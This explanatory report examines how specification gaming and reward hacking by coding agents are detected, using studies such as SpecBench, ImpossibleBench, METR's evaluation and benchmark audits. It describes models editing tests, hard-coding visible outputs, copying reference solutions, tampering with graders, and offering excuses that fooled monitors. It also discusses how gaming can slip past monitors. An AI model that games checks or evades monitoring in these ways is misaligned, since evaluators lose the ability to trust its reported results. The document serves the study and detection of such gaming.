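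With the third check, adding the comment can get a wrong program accepted on any task. Each time the comment is rewarded, the model becomes more likely to add it to other programs, and the false-accept rate climbs from 10% towards 100%. A correction based on the original 10% doesn't help, because the reward for a pass is still 1.06 whether the program is right or is wrong but contains the comment. The Qwen Team's static judges had an error of this kind, which led a model to write longer and longer code.

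As models improve, they may also learn to exploit a persistent error in the check. A small model may pass a weak test by accident, but a stronger one might work out that the tests never use large inputs and write programs that handle only small ones. Zhang's results can't rule this out.

A check's error rates don't show what kind of errors it makes. Running the check twice on the same outputs shows how often its verdict changes at random. Grouping confirmed false accepts by task shows whether a few weak test suites cause most of them. If false accepts on unrelated tasks share a phrase, a format or an unusual length, the model may be able to learn that pattern. Labelling a new sample of passes at intervals during training, alongside any monitoring of the model's behaviour, would show whether it has started to learn it.

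## How specification gaming goes unnoticed, and how it is found

A gamed output passes a check just as a correct one does, so a system that learns to game the check looks as if it has become better at the task. Telling gaming from real improvement takes evidence that the check doesn't use, such as hidden tests, a record of how the system worked, or new labels from people.

### Two explanations for one pass rate

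In the running example, 30% of the 1,000 programs are right and 35.5% pass. Suppose the system that writes the programs learns a trick that gets more wrong programs past the check. It still writes 300 right programs, but the false-accept rate rises from 10% to 30%. Now 285 right programs and 210 wrong ones pass, so the pass rate rises to 49.5%.

Someone who measured the error rates before the change would still use them to correct the pass rate. The result is (0.495 − 0.10)/0.85, or 46% right, when the true figure is still 30%. A system that had really improved to 46% would have produced the same pass rate:

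| | The system improved | The system games the check |
|---|---|---|
| Right programs | 465 | 300 |
| Right programs that pass | 441 | 285 |
| Wrong programs that pass | 54 | 210 |
| Pass rate | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| Precision | 89% | 58% |

The pass rate depends on both the share of correct programs and the share of wrong programs that the check accepts, so it alone can't determine both, even if the check runs on a million more programs.

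Rerunning the check on old labelled programs doesn't help either. That is a good way to notice that a judge has changed, but this check hasn't changed and still passes 10% of the old wrong programs. People have to label new programs, though a few labels are enough to detect an error this large. If the old rates still held, about two in a random sample of 20 passing programs would be wrong, but here eight or nine would be.

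Knowing when to check for gaming is harder. People hope for a rising pass rate, so they rarely pay for labels when they see one. Even a steady pass rate can hide gaming if the share of correct programs is falling.

### Hidden tests of features in combination

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compares how coding agents do on tests they can see and on tests they can't. Its 30 tasks range from a program that reads the JSON data format, about 1,500 lines long in the reference version, to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. For each task, the agent receives a specification, some starter code and an average of 59 visible tests, which it can run repeatedly while it revises its program. An average of 93 more tests are hidden from it.

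Each visible test covers a single feature, while the hidden tests combine features. For a database, the visible tests check separately that the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A hidden test may combine all three in one query. According to Zhao and colleagues, the hidden tests require nothing beyond the specification, and a reference program passes both suites. They call the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate the "reward hacking gap".

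In most settings, agents scored close to 100% on the visible tests, so those scores barely distinguished good programs from bad ones. Scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code's were 43 to 48 points below its visible scores, whichever of three search methods guided its revisions. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Its code handled each feature separately, so the part that grouped rows could not find columns from a joined table.

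The abstract says that the gap grows by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. The main text gives 27 points and explains that this is the growth in the 90th percentile (the gap that only the worst tenth of runs exceed), not in the average gap, which also grows with size. Code size is the length of the reference program, not of the agent's own code.

The fit is also weak, with an R-squared of 0.21, so size leaves about four fifths of the variation unexplained. The study includes about 2,000 runs but only 30 tasks, and the tasks differ in more than length. Most of the short ones use Python, while the longest use C or Go. The trend can't predict the gap for any particular program, but it is a good reason to be wary of clean test results on large programs, since the largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000.

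### Gaming or lack of skill

Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as a sign of gaming. But weaker models had larger gaps, which incompetence could also explain. An agent that honestly tries to build a database but can't make its features work together will pass the simple tests and fail the ones that combine features.

Several of the paper's own results support this objection. When Zhao and colleagues sorted the programs by type of failure, deliberate exploits were rare. Much more often, features did not work together, and Zhao and colleagues say the agent is not deliberately gaming the tests in those cases.

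The SpecBench paper also reports results for a C compiler that Claude wrote under human supervision, without using SpecBench. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Nearly all of the gap came from invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected. Its developers had relied on GCC's torture tests, which check only that valid programs work. A gap can therefore appear even when nobody has optimised for the visible tests.

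Showing agents some combined tests had mixed results. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, but that task has only 11 hidden tests, so the change could amount to three tests. The gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler task and hardly moved on several others. Those agents may have lacked the skill to make the features work together, whatever tests they saw.

Lack of skill doesn't explain everything, however. In one run on the compiler task, the agent wrote a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later wrote a program that only stored the expected outputs of the visible tests. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search method selected it because its visible score was higher.

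An earlier study in the paper's appendix also suggests that optimisation matters. Agents tried to speed up kernels, small routines that run on graphics processors. After 10 rounds of revision, the share of tasks that improved on the visible measure was 26.4 points higher than the share that improved on the hidden one, and after 100 rounds it was 57.8 points higher. The models did not change between rounds, so lack of skill alone can't explain the growth. But some of the growth may not come from gaming, because the visible measure timed each kernel by itself, while the hidden one timed the training of a whole model. A kernel that really is faster makes little difference to the hidden measure if training spends little time on it.

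The gap is therefore best read as how much visible scores overstate performance on the hidden tests. Someone deciding whether to trust a clean test report needs to know this, whatever the cause. A program that fails every test in both suites also has a gap of zero, so a zero gap does not by itself show that a program works. To isolate gaming, researchers could have the same agent build the same programs without seeing the visible tests. If the gap were larger when the agent could see them, the difference would be the effect of optimising against them.

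### Tests that contradict the specification

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removes most of this ambiguity by using tests that no honest solution can pass. The researchers had a language model alter tests from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench Verified to contradict the task descriptions. In one version, a single expected result changes, so if a function should return 4 for the input 2, the altered test expects 5. In another, the suite contains both the original test and the altered one, so it contradicts itself. For SWE-bench, the researchers discarded altered tests that the original fix or the unchanged code still passed.

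Under the instructions, the agent must follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and report any test that is wrong. An agent that obeys them scores 0%, so any pass shows that the agent violated the specification, without anyone having to read the program.

OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered result and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with one altered result. The agents' methods included editing the tests, recognising the tested inputs, and changing how the program compares values.

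These rates depended heavily on the conditions. On the contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's rate was 92% with loose instructions and 1% with the strictest ones. On SWE-bench, stricter instructions lowered its rate much less, from 66% to 54%. Letting the agent stop and hand the task to a person cut the rate further, to 9%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but worsened results on the original tasks.

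A cheating rate therefore depends on the model's instructions and its access to the tests, as well as on the model itself. *ImpossibleBench* measures how readily a model takes a shortcut when nothing else will pass, so its cheating rate can't serve as a false-accept rate for ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists.

Anthropic has tested newer models on its own set of impossible coding problems. According to *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's results, Claude Mythos Preview gamed 37.5% of them, or 20.0% when instructed not to. The corresponding figures for Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%. These rates aren't comparable with those from *ImpossibleBench*, which uses different problems. All four figures are multiples of 2.5%, which would fit a test with only 40 attempts per condition.

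*ImpossibleBench* can also measure how well a monitor detects shortcuts, because every passing attempt is known to use one. Zhong and colleagues had two Claude models read the records of such attempts. The models detected 86% to 89% of the shortcuts on LiveCodeBench. On the longer SWE-bench tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 detected 42% to 50% and Claude Opus 4 detected 57% to 65%. In one missed case, an agent had to replace two outdated settings in Django, but the altered test required an outdated one to take priority. The agent followed the test and described this as backward compatibility, and the monitor accepted the explanation.

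### Monitoring how the agent works

For *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team trained a model with a monitor that compares each attempt's commands, edits and network accesses with a list of suspicious patterns, such as searching for the original fix. When an attempt matches a pattern, the training algorithm lowers its reward.

The team had already removed later changes from the projects' histories and switched off network access where the task did not need it. With these safeguards in place, most suspicious behaviour was associated with a lower pass rate. Attempts that tampered with the grading machinery passed 41.5% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all attempts. Agents may tamper mainly when they are already failing, so the lower rate doesn't show that tampering is useless. The main exception was retrieving parts of the original solution, which occurred in only 4.3% of attempts,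 but 72.3% of those passed.

The table shows average results on three versions of SWE-bench, as shares of all attempts. The last row adds the first two.

| Attempts | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Pass, and the monitor flags them | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Pass, and the monitor does not flag them ("clean") | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The model trained without the monitor had the higher pass rate on all three benchmarks, so anyone who chose between the two models by their test results would have picked it. But the monitor flagged about 42% of its passes. Its pass rate could also rise during training while a growing share of its successes relied on shortcuts.

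A pass also counts as clean if the monitor doesn't flag it. During training, the team penalised behaviour that the monitor flagged, then used the same monitor to measure how much gaming remained. That figure can fall because the model games less or because it games in ways the monitor doesn't recognise.

Suppose the monitor detects 60% of the 140 extra wrong programs that the trick gets past the check in the running example. Training then eliminates the 84 it detects and leaves the other 56. The monitor now detects no gaming, although two fifths of the extra wrong programs remain. Its detection rate is now out of date in the same way as the check's false-accept rate.

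People, or a monitor that played no part in training, could independently check a random sample of attempts by both models. The sample would have to include attempts the first monitor did not flag. This would show how much gaming that monitor misses and how often it flags legitimate work.

Even without such a sample, some real improvement seems likely, because the monitor would have to make large errors to account for the whole gain in clean passes. Either about a third of the monitored model's clean passes would have to be unrecognised gaming, with none among the unmonitored model's, or about 71% of the unmonitored model's flagged passes would have to be legitimate. A mixture of smaller errors could also account for the gain. The 0.56% figure is much less certain as an estimate of how much gaming remains.

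### How to score an attempt that cheated

Once evaluators find cheating, they must decide how to count it. METR (2026) faced this problem in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment, or using strategies the task disallows, to improve a result. GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software.

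| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest of the three estimates is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three use the same attempts. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model could not have done those tasks without cheating, and counting it as success assumes it could. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Any cheating METR did not detect counts as success under all three methods.

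METR does not consider any of these figures robust. It used additional benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that the model was not far ahead of others. Rerunning the affected tasks with the shortcuts blocked would be more informative, if the evaluators could find them all.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model's misbehaviour was so easy to see. OpenAI had avoided training against the model's written reasoning, which reduces the pressure on a model to conceal its intentions. METR says it could become more worried about serious misalignment if later models showed far fewer problems, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

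### When detected gaming falls

The newest models show less gaming in at least one audit. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,810 passing attempts on five benchmarks. A program first searched each record for warning signs. An LLM judge then decided whether the agent had earned the pass, a second judge challenged that decision, and another model settled disagreements.

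The audit counts a pass as a violation only if the record shows that the agent used a specific bypass or misrepresented its work, did so knowingly, and thereby affected or tried to affect its grade. If the agent did not earn the pass but the evidence falls short of this standard, the audit classes the pass as "unearned". The table shows the share of tasks with at least one violation on the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, counting only tasks that all the models in a comparison passed.

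| Developer | Earlier model | Peak | Newest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

Part of the fall in the violation rate is a selection effect. A model that stops copying the solution to a task may fail it, and the task then drops out of the comparison. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had violated the rules on 12 of those 13. On the remaining 36 tasks, Fable 5's violation rate was 67%, so selection explains only about seven percentage points of the fall.

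METR's worry only partly applies here. Most of the gaming involved finding the reference solution in a project's history, and the commands for this appear in the record whatever reasons the model gives. But gaming is normally labelled a "violation" only if there is evidence that the agent acted knowingly, so a model that wrote less about its intentions could be labelled "unearned" instead without behaving differently. Luo and colleagues also gave some models more access than others to project histories and the network, which may account for some of the differences between models.

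Only a small set of human labels supports the audit. Two of the researchers labelled 39 attempts separately and agreed on 31, and the LLM judges matched them on all 31. The judges' true error rate could still be as high as 9%. This result also excludes the eight attempts on which the researchers disagreed, which were probably the hardest.

### Rebuilding checks as models improve

*The Verification Horizon* claims that no fixed reward function stays effective as a model becomes more capable, so developers must keep improving their checks alongside the model. The Qwen Team applies this to its monitor by sampling recent attempts at regular intervals during training, prioritizing those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor. An agent searches these attempts for new shortcuts, and the team adds the recurring ones to the monitor's list.

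The team compared this updated monitor with no monitor, so the results don't show that a fixed list would have failed. The claim is also too broad, because a proof checker given the right theorem stays reliable however capable the prover becomes, and Zhang's small models did not game their weak tests more as training went on.

The audit by Luo and colleagues gives better evidence for a narrower claim, that a flaw can be almost harmless until a more capable model is tested. GPT-5.1 violated the rules on only 2% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks in the comparison, while GPT-5.6 Sol violated them on 68%. Anyone who audited the benchmark with only the older model would have concluded that it needed little fixing.

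Blocking a known shortcut may not be enough. In one repair, a patch stopped the recorded exploit, but agents could still reach the same information another way. To test each repair, Luo and colleagues therefore replay the old exploit, confirm that the reference solution still passes, let agents attempt the task again, and audit the new passes by the original standard. After the final repairs, no agent reached the protected information, and the judges considered every pass legitimate. Luo and colleagues report only three such repairs, so it isn't clear how well the method works on a large benchmark.

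Developers can also look for weaknesses before an agent exploits them. Luo and colleagues describe a project in which one agent attacks the tests, another strengthens them, and a third confirms that legitimate solutions still pass. On KernelBench, a set of tasks for speeding up kernels, this cut the attacker's success rate from 62% to 0%, though the result covers only the attacks this agent could find.

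*SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified, which lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score from 74.4% to 58.0% and GPT-5.2's from 71.8% to 56.8%. The weaker original tests had inflated the scores but barely affected the order of the leading models. Some of the drop may come from correct patches that the new tests wrongly reject, as happened with MBPP+.

When developers rebuild a check, they also lose the ability to compare old and new scores directly. If they keep the older models' outputs, they can run the new check on those outputs and see whether a change in score comes from the model or the check.

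### What each method can miss

| Method | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Programs that satisfy only the visible tests | Copied solutions that work; faults that neither suite covers |
| Tests that contradict the specification | A model's readiness to take shortcuts | Shortcuts it takes only on ordinary tasks |
| Monitoring the agent's actions | Copying and tampering, even if the program works | Unfamiliar tricks; actions with a plausible excuse |
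| Reading the model's reasoning | Signs that it knew it was cheating | Intentions that it doesn't write down |
| Attacking the check in advance | Weaknesses that no agent has used yet | Weaknesses the attacker overlooks; how often agents use the others |
| Blocking a shortcut and rerunning | How far the score depended on it | Other ways to the same result |
| Human labels on a random sample | Any wrong output that reviewers can recognise | Rare gaming; copying, if reviewers see only the finished work |

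Hidden tests and monitoring catch different problems. A correct solution copied from the internet passes any fair hidden test, but the agent's network accesses reveal the copying. Hidden tests catch a database whose features don't work together, even though it leaves nothing suspicious in the record. Copying counts as gaming if the person wants to measure the model's skill, but it may not if they only need a working program.

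Adding judges of the same kind helps less, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In *ProgramBench* (2026), agents had to rebuild existing programs from scratch. When the agents had internet access, a majority of nine LLM judges flagged cheating on 20% to 36% of tasks for the three stronger models, mostly for looking up the source code.

Hidden tests also lose value with use. Each time a developer chooses between models by their hidden scores, or tells an agent which hidden tests it failed, those tests become more like visible ones. Sion and April recommend that the system that builds a program should not start, configure or stop the one that verifies it, and that the verifier's objective should not depend on whether the builder succeeds.

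Reviewers can estimate how much a monitor misses by checking a random sample of passes, provided they see the record of each attempt as well as the finished work. Suppose they find 20 gamed passes among 100, and the monitor had flagged 12 of those 20. Its detection rate is about 60%, so if it never flags honest work, the true number of gamed passes is about 1.7 times the number it flags. But with only 20 gamed passes, the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from about 36% to 81%, so the multiplier could be from about 1.2 to 2.8.
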